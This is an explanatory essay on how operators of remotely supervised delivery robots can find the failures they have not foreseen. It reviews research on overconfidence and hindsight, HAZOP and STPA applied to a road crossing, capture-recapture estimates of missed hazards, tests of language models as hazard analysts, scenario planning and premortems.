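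Suppose the delivery company writes down 98% ranges for 50 quantities, from the number of calls for help to the time a supervisor takes to answer them. If the ranges were well calibrated, about one of the 50 true values would fall outside its range. At the rates in those experiments, between 10 and 25 would. If the company hires just enough supervisors for the top of its range, it has a much smaller margin than it thinks.

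People are also too sure of their answers to simple questions. In one experiment, 66 people decided which of two causes of death was more common and stated the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right 73% of the time, not the 99% those odds imply. At a million to one, they were right 90% of the time. Most people in these studies were willing to bet real money on their odds and lost, though the researchers returned the money afterwards. A twenty-minute lecture on probability and calibration helped only somewhat.

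Specialists have made similar errors. Seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed, and each gave a range that should have had a 50% chance of containing the actual height. None of the ranges contained it. If the engineers' errors had been independent, the chance of this would have been 1 in 128, but they all judged the same embankment and may have shared a mistaken assumption. A large American study of nuclear reactor safety, published in 1975, set its ranges by a procedure that had produced overconfidence in experiments. The committee that reviewed the study was certain that the ranges were too narrow but could not say by how much.

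In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) attributed overconfidence partly to people looking for evidence that supports their answer and disregarding evidence against it. In their first experiment, people's confidence matched their accuracy better when they listed reasons for and against each possible answer before choosing one. In the second, listing reasons helped only when the reasons were against the chosen answer. An engineer who is 98% sure that a robot can handle wet kerbs could spend five minutes writing down reasons it might not.

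Overprecision varies with the person and the question, so an operator can't correct for it by widening every range by a standard factor. The operator's own record is a better guide, if it has kept one. If the true value fell outside a company's 98% ranges a third of the time last year, the company should widen this year's ranges. Even well-judged ranges cover only quantities that somebody thought to estimate, so they leave out the effects of situations nobody listed.

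### Surprises that look obvious afterwards

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see a past event as more predictable than it was. In experiments Fischhoff published in 1975, people read about a historical conflict, and some also read how it supposedly ended. Those who read an ending gave it a higher probability than those who did not, even when Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they did not know it.

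Hindsight bias makes it hard to judge an operator's foresight fairly. Anyone who knows that a woman was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe can see that Uber's software needed a goal for pedestrians away from crosswalks. Before the crash, that was one of a great many design details. The omission was still serious, particularly since Uber's supervisors had met people crossing there, but it was harder to notice in 2017 than it is after reading the accident report.

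Developers can apply the same hindsight to their users. *The Inconvenient Public*, a paper on product liability, describes how producers find it obvious after an accident what the user should have seen or done. They remember the care that went into the design and see no ambiguity in the instructions. A company that reasons this way may record its own failure to foresee a situation as a supervisor's mistake.

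Hindsight can also make an operator's foresight look better than it was. After a robot drives through a glass bus shelter, the list entry "walls and street furniture" seems to have covered the case. Two people scoring the same list after the crash could therefore disagree, one concluding that the company should have known and the other that it did. Specific, dated predictions leave less room for such disagreement. For example, the prediction "The robot will stop for a sheet of clear glass in at least nine approaches out of ten" is right or wrong regardless of what anyone remembers thinking.

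### What drivers and supervisors know about a system's limits

People who use or supervise a system form expectations about where it will fail, and the operator's plans usually depend on those expectations being roughly right. Some of the more detailed evidence comes from adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a chosen speed and slows it to maintain a distance from the vehicle ahead. Its sensors cannot handle every situation, so the driver sometimes has to step in.

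Matthias Beggiato and Josef Krems studied how drivers learn these limits. Beggiato's doctoral thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, describes a simulator experiment with 51 drivers in three equal groups. One group read a correct description of the system, another read one that left out its problems, and the third read one that added problems that never occurred. All of them then drove the same 56 kilometres of motorway three times within six weeks, with identical cruise control.

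Drivers also worked on a visual task during each drive. The researchers used their pace on it to measure awareness, since a driver who expects trouble should pay less attention to the task. Correctly informed drivers slowed down on the task when a situation arose that the system might not handle. Drivers given the idealised description did so only after they had met the problem once. Their trust in the system fell steadily over the three drives, while the trust of correctly informed drivers grew, although both groups had met the same failures. Drivers given the extra warnings trusted the system less at first, but their trust also grew.

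With experience, all three groups of drivers came to understand the system more accurately, but they were learning from the problems they met. Limits they had read about but not experienced tended to drop out of their understanding, and drivers who had expected problems that never came were already less alert on the second drive.

The forgotten problems in this experiment were not real, but a companion study on the road showed that people forget real ones too. Fifteen drivers read the relevant parts of the owner's manual and drove the same route ten times over two months. Their learning and trust levelled off after the fifth drive, or about three and a half hours of driving, and they gradually forgot the limits they had not encountered. The thesis recommends reminding drivers of the limits periodically.

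Forgetting limits that rarely come up is a problem for an operator that relies on supervisors to catch rare failures. A supervisor who sees a robot fail in low sun every week will remember that problem, but may forget that the robot cannot detect wet concrete if it has not come up since the training course. The samples of 51 and 15 drivers are small, and supervising several robots remotely is different from driving, but watching more machines from further away seems unlikely to improve memory of their limits.

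Knowing a system's limits seems to affect what people do when it fails. *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2015) compared drivers who already used the system with drivers who did not. The users' understanding of the system influenced how they reacted to a failure, but their trust in it did not. The study had only 26 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest effect of trust. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues add that many drivers have only a rudimentary understanding of the system and trust it too much.

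*How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026) examines how people form expectations of robots controlled by one large learned program that can attempt many tasks. Participants decided whether they would want a robot arm to do a household job, such as pouring corn from a bowl into a pan. In the example from the instructions, they learned that the robot estimated its chance of success at 8 in 10, that it might spill the corn on the floor or fail to pour it, and that it had succeeded in 3 of 5 attempts at pouring milk.

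By the usual statistical standard, 3 successes out of 5 are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%, and that range doesn't account for the difference between milk and corn. The two listed failures are in effect a very short fault tree without an "all other problems" branch. Judging by the car experiments, a reader would probably give little thought to the arm dropping the bowl or knocking over the pan.

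*Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026) measures how different errors change people's opinion of a robot. In the study, 326 people watched videos of a robot arm trying to put a plastic bottle in a bin. The study distinguishes slips, lapses and mistakes, which in research on human error usually mean a right action done badly, a forgotten step and a wrong plan. It also examines whether a later success changes the effect of an earlier failure. Viewers did not know that a person was controlling the arm remotely to produce each kind of error. The ratings can therefore show how errors affect people's opinion of a robot, but not whether people can predict where an autonomous robot will fail.

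### From the laboratory to an engineering team

Many of these experiments tested students individually on questions outside their work. Strigini (1996), in *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits*, reviewed the research for people who assess safety-critical software and other complex products. He warns that his selection leans pessimistic and that a laboratory average can't show how a particular expert will perform. He still considers the results reason enough to examine the expert and the problem before trusting an intuitive estimate.

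The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued that people reason fairly well about counts, and that experimenters create many reasoning errors by asking for the probabilities of single events. This may explain some famous results, but it explains little about the errors in the fault-tree experiments, which asked for counts (how many delays out of every 100).

Strigini expects experts to be fairly reliable at finding errors in a design, because they recognise the signs of errors they have seen before. Omissions give fewer signs, so to judge whether a fault tree is complete, an expert has to compare it with other trees and remember what those turned out to lack. He adds that this kind of expertise requires a large and fair sample of past problems, and feedback on whether earlier judgements were right. A team that runs delivery robots gets both for blocked pavements, which happen every day, but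 neither for a situation that arises once in several years.

Even quick feedback does not help people who do not look at it. Strigini cites an experiment in which software engineers believed they had found more faults by testing programs than by reading them, although the experiment's log showed that they had found more by reading.

Some evidence of omissions comes from finished professional work. A post in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, cites a 2006 review by Greenwell, Knight, Holloway and Pease, who looked for faulty reasoning in three safety cases, including one for a nuclear waste repository, and found omitted evidence in all three. Three cases are very few, and leaving evidence out of an argument is different from overlooking a hazard, but teams of specialists wrote these documents and had every reason to be thorough.

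A team has advantages over a student answering a questionnaire, because its members can pool their lists of possible failures and use structured procedures to go through a design item by item. Pooling helps most when the members know different things, so a street cleaner or a wheelchair user may add more to a robot company's list than a fifth engineer who trained with the other four.

Very high safety targets are especially hard to judge because hardly anyone has the relevant experience. An engineer who predicts that a product will fail less than once in a billion hours would need to have seen several similar products demonstrably meet that target for the prediction to be credible. Strigini is more inclined to believe an engineer who predicts that a product will miss such a target, since that engineer may well have seen other projects fail.

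## Structured hazard analysis and how complete it is

A hazard analysis is a structured procedure for listing what could go wrong with a system and why. It breaks that broad question into many narrow ones, which should help analysts find causes they would not think of unprompted. Two widely used procedures, HAZOP and STPA, are easiest to understand when applied to a small function. Suppose the delivery robot stops at the kerb of a side street and sends video to a supervisor. The supervisor checks for traffic and taps "cross", and the robot drives to the other side at walking pace.

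### HAZOP on a road crossing

Engineers in the chemical industry developed HAZOP (hazard and operability study) in the 1960s. Rushton, Gowers and colleagues describe the classical form in *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations*. A team from several disciplines works under an independent leader, who combines a guide word with a location or an action to give a deviation from what the designers intended. The team looks for the deviation's causes and consequences and decides whether anyone needs to act on it. For the step "the robot drives across when the supervisor taps 'cross'", part of the worksheet might look like this:

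| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | The robot stays where it is | A wheel is caught on the kerb | It blocks the ramp for a wheelchair user |
| More | The robot crosses too fast | The road slopes down to the far side | It cannot stop for someone on the far pavement |
| Late | The robot starts several seconds after the tap | The mobile signal is weak | The gap in the traffic has closed |
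| Part of | The robot stops halfway | It mistakes a drain cover for an obstacle | It stands in the path of a car |

For "late", the team might ask the engineers to make the robot ignore any command more than a second old. The leader then takes the next guide word and, when there are none left, moves on to another step, such as sending the video.

A team uses guide words to work through many deviations, but Rushton and colleagues say that the result depends critically on how well the leader and team interpret them. Some are catch-alls that are hard to examine thoroughly. "Other than", for example, covers anything else the robot might do at the kerb, and a tired team might spend only a minute on it. A team can also consider the right deviation and still miss a cause.

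Rushton and colleagues surveyed ten companies with offshore installations and found that most had altered the industry's guidelines in their own way. Some recorded only the items that needed action, while others made an entry for every guide word. The fuller record is more useful for judging completeness, because if the worksheet has no entry for "late", a reader cannot tell whether the team found no problem or never considered it. Taylor argued in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses* (1981) that analysts should know which types of hazard they have found and which they have not investigated.

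### STPA on the same crossing

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats accidents as failures of control. Its creator, Nancy Leveson of MIT, sets out four steps in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026).

The team first names the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Here the loss is an injury, and the hazard is the robot being in the road when a driver cannot avoid it. The team then draws the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands and what information comes back. The supervisor commands the robot's software, the software commands the motors, and the robot sends video and position data back to the supervisor.

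Next, the team asks when each command would be unsafe. For "cross", the answers might be:

- **Given:** the supervisor sends it while a car is approaching.
- **Withheld:** the supervisor does not send it, and the robot blocks the ramp while a wheelchair user waits in the road.
- **Mistimed:** the supervisor sends it after the gap in traffic has started to close.
- **Stopped too soon or continued too long:** the command lapses when the robot is halfway across.

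Finally, the team works out how each of these could happen. A supervisor might send "cross" in front of a car because the video is two seconds old and the screen does not show the delay. A car at 40 kilometres per hour travels about 22 metres in that time. The supervisor may also believe the robot will not enter the road if it detects a car, although the engineers designed it to follow the supervisor's command. Leveson explains such cases using the "process model", the controller's picture of the current state of whatever it controls. Accidents can happen when that picture is wrong, even if every part works as designed.

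A good HAZOP team could find the delayed video by applying the guide word "late". The mistaken belief about who checks for cars is harder to find with guide words, because neither the robot nor the supervisor deviates from what the designers intended. Uber made a similar mistake in Tempe when it misjudged how reliably a supervisor would make up for the software's shortcomings.

An analysis can be incomplete even when every cell of either worksheet is filled in. If analysts leave the traffic-light controller out of the control structure, STPA will not produce any questions about it.

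### Suokas's three measures

Researchers have tried to measure how much these procedures miss. *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis* (Suokas, 1985), a Finnish dissertation, tested HAZOP and a method called work safety analysis against three standards. *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) gives the formulas for measuring this.

| Measure | Number of hazards that... | Divided by the number that... |
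|---|---|---|
| Reliability | one analyst or team found | everyone in the experiment found |
| Coverage | the method found | all the methods found, within the scope of the method under test |
| Validity | appear in accident reports and that the method found | appear in accident reports |

Suokas's "coverage" compares a method with other methods, not with the situations a system meets in use. HAZOP's coverage was 89%, but its validity was 71%, meaning it missed 29% of the hazards in the accident reports. Its reliability reached 100% in only one of three experiments, and fell as low as 50% when Suokas also counted the deviations and standing conditions that contribute to accidents.

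Validity is the most informative of the three because accidents happen whether or not anyone imagined them. It is also the hardest to obtain. Caseley and colleagues point out that a system may be retired before its accidents have revealed every hazard. The hazards that appear in reports are probably the more frequent ones, which analysts should find easier to foresee, so 71% may overstate how well the method predicts rare events. The results also come from a few industrial cases in the 1980s and may not apply to robots.

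Suokas attributed many of the omissions to the way analysts search. HAZOP gives them prompts but no fixed routine, so different teams can reach different answers. Experience did not always help. In one case, the most experienced practitioner found the fewest hazards.

### Two contractors and one requirement

Caseley and colleagues had an unusual opportunity to compare two full-scale hazard analyses of the same kind of equipment, which two contractors were competing to provide to the UK Ministry of Defence for use on a land vehicle. Both contractors worked from the same user requirement and safety standard, and used HAZOP, checklists and experience from similar projects. They spent similar time on the early safety work (344 and 350 hours), and a ministry assessor judged their main safety engineers competent.

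An independent safety auditor compared the contractors' hazard lists halfway through the assessment phase. A different auditor repeated the comparison at the end without seeing the earlier results. Matching the entries took judgement. "Exposure to excessive noise" and "high audible noise level" clearly overlap, but the second could also mean that noise gives away a military position. One contractor wrote "human error" where the other had separate entries for stress, poor training and poor manuals. Some entries had no match. Only one contractor listed excessive vibration, and only the other listed inadequate ventilation.

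The researchers then used capture-recapture, a method biologists use to estimate animal populations. Suppose a biologist tags and releases 20 fish in a lake, then later catches 30, of which 15 have tags. Half of the later catch is tagged, so the 20 tagged fish are probably about half the population, which gives an estimate of 40 fish. For hazards, one contractor's list corresponds to the tagged fish and the other's to the later catch. If the contractors found N1 and N2 hazards, with N12 in common, the estimated total is N1 × N2 / N12.

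| | Midpoint | End |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor 1 (N1) | 45 | 40 |
| Contractor 2 (N2) | 33 | 41 |
| Found by both (N12) | 22 | 35 |
| Different hazards found in all | 56 | 46 |
| Estimated total | 45 × 33 / 22 = 67.5 | 40 × 41 / 35 = 46.9 |
| Estimated number that both missed | 11.5 | 0.9 |
| Share of the total each found | 67% and 49% | 85% and 87.5% |

The midpoint figures leave out some optional features that the ministry later dropped. Including those features adds eight hazards, none of them shared, and raises the estimate from 67.5 to 83.6.

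Caseley and colleagues suggest that the improvement reflects a maturing analysis, and that it may be reasonable to expect to find about 85% of hazards early in a project. The comparison also let the ministry tell the winning contractor about some of its potential omissions. But the two columns are hard to reconcile, because by the midpoint the contractors had already listed 56 different hazards, more than the total estimated at the end. They may have merged or removed entries as their designs developed, or the second auditor may have accepted looser matches. Either way, the fall from 11.5 missing hazards to 0.9 does not show that the contractors found ten of the missing ones.

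### When the estimate is too low or too high

The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. Contractor 2 then finds the same share of the hazards contractor 1 found as it does of all hazards, so N12 / N1 equals N2 / N, where N is the unknown total. Solving for N gives the formula.

Some hazards are harder to find than others, which can make the estimate far too low. Suppose there are 100 hazards, 50 easy and 50 hard, and each team has a 90% chance of finding any easy one and a 10% chance of finding any hard one. On average, each team finds 50 hazards, 45 easy and 5 hard. Both teams find 40.5 of the easy hazards (81% of 50) and 0.5 of the hard ones (1% of 50), so they share 41. The estimated total is 50 × 50 / 41, or about 61. Together the teams have found 59, so by this estimate they have missed about two hazards, when they have actually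 missed 41.

Shared training and checklists have the same effect because they lead both teams to the same entries. The defence contractors used similar techniques, so their final estimate of about one missing hazard is probably too low.

Differences between the designs push the estimate the other way. One contractor's design used more toxic materials than the other's. If a hazard exists in only one design, the other team cannot find it, which reduces the overlap between the teams' findings and raises the estimated total. An operator can avoid this problem by giving both teams the same design.

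Matching decisions can raise or lower the estimate. If the second auditor had rejected five of the 35 matches, the estimated total would have been 40 × 41 / 30, or 54.7, and the number of hazards missed by both contractors would have risen from about one to about four. Capture-recapture is therefore more useful for detecting missing hazards than for ruling them out. If the matching is sound, a small overlap between two analyses of the same design is good evidence that many hazards are missing, but a large overlap may only mean that both teams found the easy ones.

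Even teams that identify the same hazard may disagree about its severity. The contractors gave the same severity rating to 23 of their 35 shared hazards, but in two cases one contractor rated a hazard negligible and the other rated it catastrophic. Caseley and colleagues found reasonable explanations for most of the large differences, such as the toxic materials.

### Comparing one method with another

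According to *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023), one way to judge a method is to compare its results with the hazards reported over a system's lifetime. Researchers more often compare methods with each other.

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) compared STPA, fault trees, and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which lists how each component could fail and what would follow. They divided 21 students into three groups, and each group applied a different method to each of three systems: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system. The researchers counted the software safety requirements the groups wrote.

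| Method | Share of requirements ("recall") | Share of requirement types | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44.3% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 32.6% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23.1% | 30% | 88 minutes |

STPA took 23% longer than FMEA and produced 36% more requirements, so the extra time alone does not explain its longer lists. But the recall figures add up to exactly 100%, which would be surprising if the methods found many of the same requirements and the researchers counted each only once. The figures probably measure the relative length of each list, and they cannot measure what all three methods missed. The share of types is better evidence that STPA has broader coverage, though it comes from only nine group analyses by people with little safety experience.

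Leveson describes a comparison by Jamal and colleagues (2022) that used experienced teams. A HAZOP team analysed part of a fertiliser plant before it opened and produced 436 actions, but missed the need to close a gas supply valve when another unit shut down. This omission contributed to a hydrogen fire. An STPA team later analysed the same design without knowing about the fire and found the problem. The STPA team had less than half as many people and less than half as much time.

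The result is impressive because the fire provides a standard that neither team chose. But the fire is a single incident that HAZOP had already missed, so the comparison could not have favored HAZOP. A fair test would also include incidents that an earlier STPA had missed. Leveson, who has an interest in STPA's success, says that very few scientific comparisons with HAZOP exist and calls for more. The case still supports using STPA where software and people share control, as they do when a supervisor sends a robot across a road.

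### Language models as hazard analysts

Large language models can fill in a hazard worksheet in minutes, but checking it is harder because a poor analysis can look much like a good one. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) gave four models the same plant diagram and compared their worksheets with an expert's. All four scored above 86% for similarity to the expert's worksheet, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid. The safeguards they proposed were mostly procedures for people to follow. The models included GPT-4o and others that are now well out of date.

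Newer models also have trouble with details. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, on 1,000 cases from industrial car projects. In each case, the car produced drive force that nobody had requested, and the model had to describe the resulting danger and rate the risk. Given a few worked examples, every model scored above 0.95 out of 1 for naming the people at risk, but none scored above 0.20 for matching the experts' account of how the danger arose in that setting. The models often left out bends, slippery surfaces, poor visibility or surrounding traffic. In one case, the experts described a downhill road with another vehicle 33 metres ahead, while the model described a straight road and gave no distance. The scenario printed in the paper does not mention a slope, so that omission may not be the model's error.

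Risk ratings were worse. The best model scored 0.261 out of 1 on a measure that gives rare and common risk classes equal weight, and a simple set of rules scored 0.171. Asking the models to write out their reasoning increased the share of safety-relevant cases that they wrongly rated as needing no special safety measures, from 14.9% to 41.0%.

Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, report that such tools are also known to invent safety standards and to write requirements too vague to test. For every command, their own tool creates a blank entry for each of STPA's four types of unsafe action, and the model has to fill in each entry or explain why it does not apply. This keeps the model from skipping an entry, but the model also draws up the list of controllers and commands, so it can still leave out a controller and all its commands.

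Using models from five vendors, the tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe actions per system. An early version showed total disagreement between models because they had used different names for the same controllers. Later, comparing entries by meaning instead of by shared words raised the match rate by 43 to 61 percentage points. A capture-recapture estimate based on two models' lists could therefore vary widely with the matching rule. Models trained on similar text may also miss the same unsafe actions, which would make the estimate too low.

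Some studies are more encouraging. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports high accuracy when models fill in parts of STPA analyses that people have built. *Safety analysis in the era of large language models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found ChatGPT inadequate when it analysed automatic emergency braking without human help, but suggests it could outperform experts if used in a carefully designed process. *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and Sujan, 2025) also found that, without human help, ChatGPT and Gemini did not follow up on their earlier answers.

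The larger tests measure how well a model reproduces expert work, but an operator most wants to know whether it can find hazards the experts missed. If a model names a real hazard that the experts overlooked, its similarity score may fall. Wu and colleagues also gave the models both the malfunction and the scenario, so their results do not show whether a model would think of a situation missing from the list. Stronger models have appeared since these tests, and some may do much better.

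The order in which a team and an AI model work may matter as much as the model itself. In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) argues that engineers who start from an AI draft spend most of their effort checking it (an estimated 60% to 70%, not a measured figure) and look less for what it omits. This is consistent with the fault-tree experiments, in which people overlooked most of what was missing from the diagram they were shown. Siddique recommends ways to avoid this, such as having people and the model work separately before someone merges their lists. An operator can do this with little extra work by asking the model for gaps only after the team has finished its own list.

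### A second team, a second method or a longer session

Giving the team more time is worthwhile if it has not finished, for instance if it rushed through the last guide words. Otherwise, more time is probably the weakest choice. Pasman and Rogers, in *HAZOP*, advise limiting sessions to half a day because productivity drops sharply in the afternoon. Kenny (2019), in *HAZOP Revalidation and Focus on Major Accident Hazards*, reports that when ExxonMobil repeated the analysis of a unit, each new HAZOP found fewer medium and high risks.

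A second team helps when the hazards found depend on who does the analysis. *PHAs at Identical Plants* (Schmidt and Herbig, 2019) compared HAZOPs from sites running the same process and found that a hazard was as likely to appear in only one site's analysis as in all of them. The second team should work without seeing the first team's list, and it will add most if its members know different things. Comparing the two lists also gives a rough idea of how many hazards are still missing, which a longer session or a second method would not show as clearly.

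A second method is better than a second team when the gaps come from the method's questions, as at the fertiliser plant, because another team would ask the same ones. At ExxonMobil's Fawley site, Kenny's team tried reviewing changes and operating records instead of repeating a full HAZOP. The first two reviews produced about half as many comments as a HAZOP would have, but found more of the significant risks. In one review, the team found that an overfill alarm had gone off 14 times since the previous risk assessment, partly because restarts had become more common. A delivery company that has analysed its robot component by component would probably gain more from STPA than from another list of component failures.

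An operator who cannot tell which kind of gap it has could start with a small trial, in which a second team analyses one function, such as crossing a side street, using the same method, and the operator compares the two lists. If the second team finds many hazards that the first team missed but the guide words should have revealed, the operator should have it analyse the other functions too. If both teams find mostly the same hazards, the operator should try a different method on that function before concluding that little is missing.

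## Scenario planning, premortems and forecasting

Hazard analysis works through a design one function at a time. Businesses and governments also use scenario planning to describe how the future might turn out, forecasting to estimate how likely each outcome is, and premortems to imagine that a plan has failed and explain why. An operator could use these methods to think of events missing from its list, judge how likely the listed events are, and prepare in ways that help whatever happens.

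For the delivery company, the first task might be to realise that a marathon could close half its streets, the second to estimate the chance of a closure on a given Sunday, and the third to arrange somewhere for robots to wait if they are stranded for any reason. A method can be good at one of these tasks and no help with another. For example, a method that estimates probabilities very well can't be applied to marathons until somebody has thought of them.

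### Four stories about the future

Scenario planning dates from the 1950s, when government agencies in the United States and France began using it for policies whose effects would last for decades. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) reports that the oil company Shell adopted the method in the late 1960s, and that Shell's response to the sudden rise in oil prices in 1973 drew other firms' attention to it. By 1981, 38% of Fortune 1000 companies said they used it.

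Planners call their stories about the future "scenarios", but these cover years of change in the surrounding world, whereas a test engineer's scenario may last four seconds. To keep the two apart, the planners' stories are "narratives" here. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, set out the eight stages of a widely used version called Intuitive Logics. The delivery company might follow them like this:

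1. Choose a question, such as how many robots will need rescuing on a bad day three years from now.
2. List the driving forces that could affect the answer, such as city rules, rival companies, residents' attitudes and the mobile network.
3. Draw diagrams of how these forces affect each other, each ending in one outcome.
4. Give each outcome two extreme but plausible values.
5. Rank the outcomes by uncertainty and by their effect on the question, and keep the top two.
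6. Cross those two in a grid with four boxes.
7. Describe each box in a few words.
8. Expand each description into a narrative that explains how the world got there.

If the company keeps the number of rival robots and the attitude of residents, stage 7 might produce this grid:

| | Residents tolerate robots | Residents resent robots |
|---|---|---|
| **Few rival robots** | Rescues are rare, and two people can handle them | People tip robots over, mostly on a few streets |
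| **Many rival robots** | Robots from different companies block each other at narrow places | The city allows robots out for only three hours a day, so every company sends its whole fleet at once |

The grid can help with the first task, because a planner who considers the two uncertainties separately may not think of the crush in the bottom right box. But the grid has room for only two uncertainties. If the mobile network ranked third at stage 5, a long network failure may not appear in any of the four narratives.

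### Does it make people less sure of themselves?

Advocates hope that scenario planning will counteract overprecision, the tendency to give ranges that are too narrow. Schoemaker tested this in 1993 with MBA students, who forecast quantities such as a company's market share and gave a range around each forecast that they thought had a 90% chance of containing the true value. After a scenario-planning exercise, their ranges were wider. In 1996, however, Kuhn and Sniezek found that psychology undergraduates who had used one or more narratives were more confident than a control group in their forecasts of matters such as Chicago's murder rate and the world's population five decades ahead.

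Phadnis and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the conflict. Schoemaker had no control group, so his students might have widened their ranges on a second attempt anyway. His students had also picked their own topics and knew more about them than the undergraduates knew about world population.

Phadnis and colleagues then ran three workshops for American transport planning agencies with experts, including owners of freight companies, transport executives and government planners. The experts judged which roads, railways and port facilities a region would need over the next 30 years. Each expert spent the morning on one narrative, with a brochure, a video and a group discussion, and heard about the other narratives in the afternoon. Before and after, the experts recorded whether the agency should make each investment and how sure they were.

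Two of the workshops tested whether overall confidence changed. In the first, the experts changed their recommendation or their confidence in 55% of 343 judgements, but they called 46% of the judgements "highly certain" both before and after. In the second, they changed 69% of 285 judgements, but average confidence only went from 0.811 to 0.814 out of 1 because increases and decreases cancelled out.

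The narratives did affect what the experts recommended. Experts became more favourable to an investment if they found it useful in one narrative, and less favourable if they found it useless. In the first workshop, the share of judgements in favour of investing fell from 80% to 73%. These workshops had no control group either, so a day of discussion with knowledgeable colleagues might explain some of the change.

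A company therefore can't count on scenario planning to correct overprecision, and it should be careful about which narratives its staff read. A team that spends a day imagining tolerant residents will probably be more eager to buy additional robots afterward.

The method is more useful for the third task. After seeing several narratives, the experts preferred investments that left more options open, and looked for ones that were useful in most of the narratives and wasteful in none. For the delivery company, a van that can collect any stranded robot would help in all four boxes of the grid, while a team that repairs vandalised robots would be needed mainly in the right-hand column.

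### Asking for a surprising number

Stage 4 of the procedure calls for outcomes that are extreme but plausible. Derbyshire and colleagues suspected that people judge plausibility largely by what has happened before, as they do with probability. If so, the instruction would keep their answers close to familiar values. They proposed asking for "surprising" values instead.

They tested it on 264 people recruited through Prolific, a website that finds research participants. All were native English speakers with a degree or equivalent qualification, but the researchers did not look for experts. After brief training, each person studied diagrams of the causes behind two quantities, monthly deaths from COVID-19 in England and the median UK house price. The diagrams came with the August 2021 figures, which were 2,989 deaths and £264,244.

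Everyone then gave a high and a low value for deaths six months later and house prices a year later. About a third of the participants gave "surprising" values, and the rest gave either "plausible" or "probable" ones. Each person saw a simple diagram for one quantity and a complex one, with more causes and links, for the other. The main measure was the gap between the high and low values, and the table shows the average gap.

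| Word in the instruction | House price, simple diagram | House price, complex diagram | Deaths, simple diagram | Deaths, complex diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprising | £174,251 | £212,619 | 39,935 | 10,120 |
| Plausible | £100,123 | £82,857 | 4,032 | 10,739 |
| Probable | £66,413 | £85,378 | 5,123 | 5,172 |

For house prices, the word "surprising" roughly doubled the range. "Plausible" and "probable" gave results much closer to each other, which supports the suspicion about stage 4. The complexity of the diagram made no significant difference.

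The result for deaths is weaker. With the complex diagram, "plausible" produced a slightly wider range than "surprising". The overall difference comes from the simple diagram, where the standard deviation was so large (124,269) that a few people probably gave enormous figures. The researchers also tested for a difference in one direction only. On the two-sided test they had assumed when planning the sample size, the difference between "surprising" and "plausible" for deaths would just miss the usual threshold for significance.

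It is also hard to tell whether anyone's beliefs changed. People asked to name a surprising value will name a more extreme one simply because of what "surprising" means. The experiment measured the width of the ranges, not whether they contained the true figures. Derbyshire and colleagues also acknowledge that their participants worked alone for about 20 minutes, while real scenario planning is done in groups and can last several days.

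The change of wording takes no extra work, though, and it addresses gaps of scale. The delivery company could ask its staff how many robots stranded in one morning would surprise them. If somebody answers forty, the company can check whether its recovery plan would cope with that many, even without knowing how likely that is. The question won't reveal a kind of event that nobody has listed, because the participants only estimate a quantity that someone else chose.

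### Imagining that the plan has failed

A premortem targets the missing events more directly. The leader tells a team that its project has failed badly, and each member silently writes down reasons why. The members take turns reading out one reason at a time until they have none left, and the project manager uses the list to improve the plan. The delivery company might begin with "It is next March, and the city has banned our robots. What happened?"

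*Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) brought the technique to a wide audience. It also contains the often-repeated claim that imagining an event has already occurred makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for it. The figure comes from a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Nancy Pennington and Edward Russo. Collins explains in *The premortem* that their study measured the number of reasons people gave and did not assess their quality. People who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons than people who considered that it might happen. A team that writes down 13 reasons instead of 10 may have found three new dangers, or it may have divided the old ones into smaller parts.

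Later trials mostly measured confidence. Collins describes one from 2010 in which 178 students assessed a plan for a lockdown during a flu epidemic. The premortem lowered their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons did. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, in *Premortem*, also found that confidence fell among 53 students who assessed a university's response to a security breach. Their second experiment, with 43 students, found no significant difference between doing the exercise alone and in a group. These trials did not establish whether the plans deserved less confidence, so they do not show that the drop was an improvement.

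*How to Catch a Black Swan*, by Gallop, reports the most relevant trial for an operator, which compared premortems with brainstorming and checked teams' lists of risks against a real project. ("Black swan" is Nassim Taleb's term for a rare, extreme event that people failed to foresee.) According to Collins, 101 experienced programme managers and engineers worked in teams of four to six on a plan to give a torpedo a new fuse that would set it off near a target instead of on contact. The plan came from a historical case, so the researchers knew which serious risks the original project had missed. Each team had 45 minutes, and a panel of senior academics scored the results. The premortem teams found more risks that the panel rated as both creative and plausible, and more of the risks that the original project had missed. At that team size, the comparison involved only about 20 teams.

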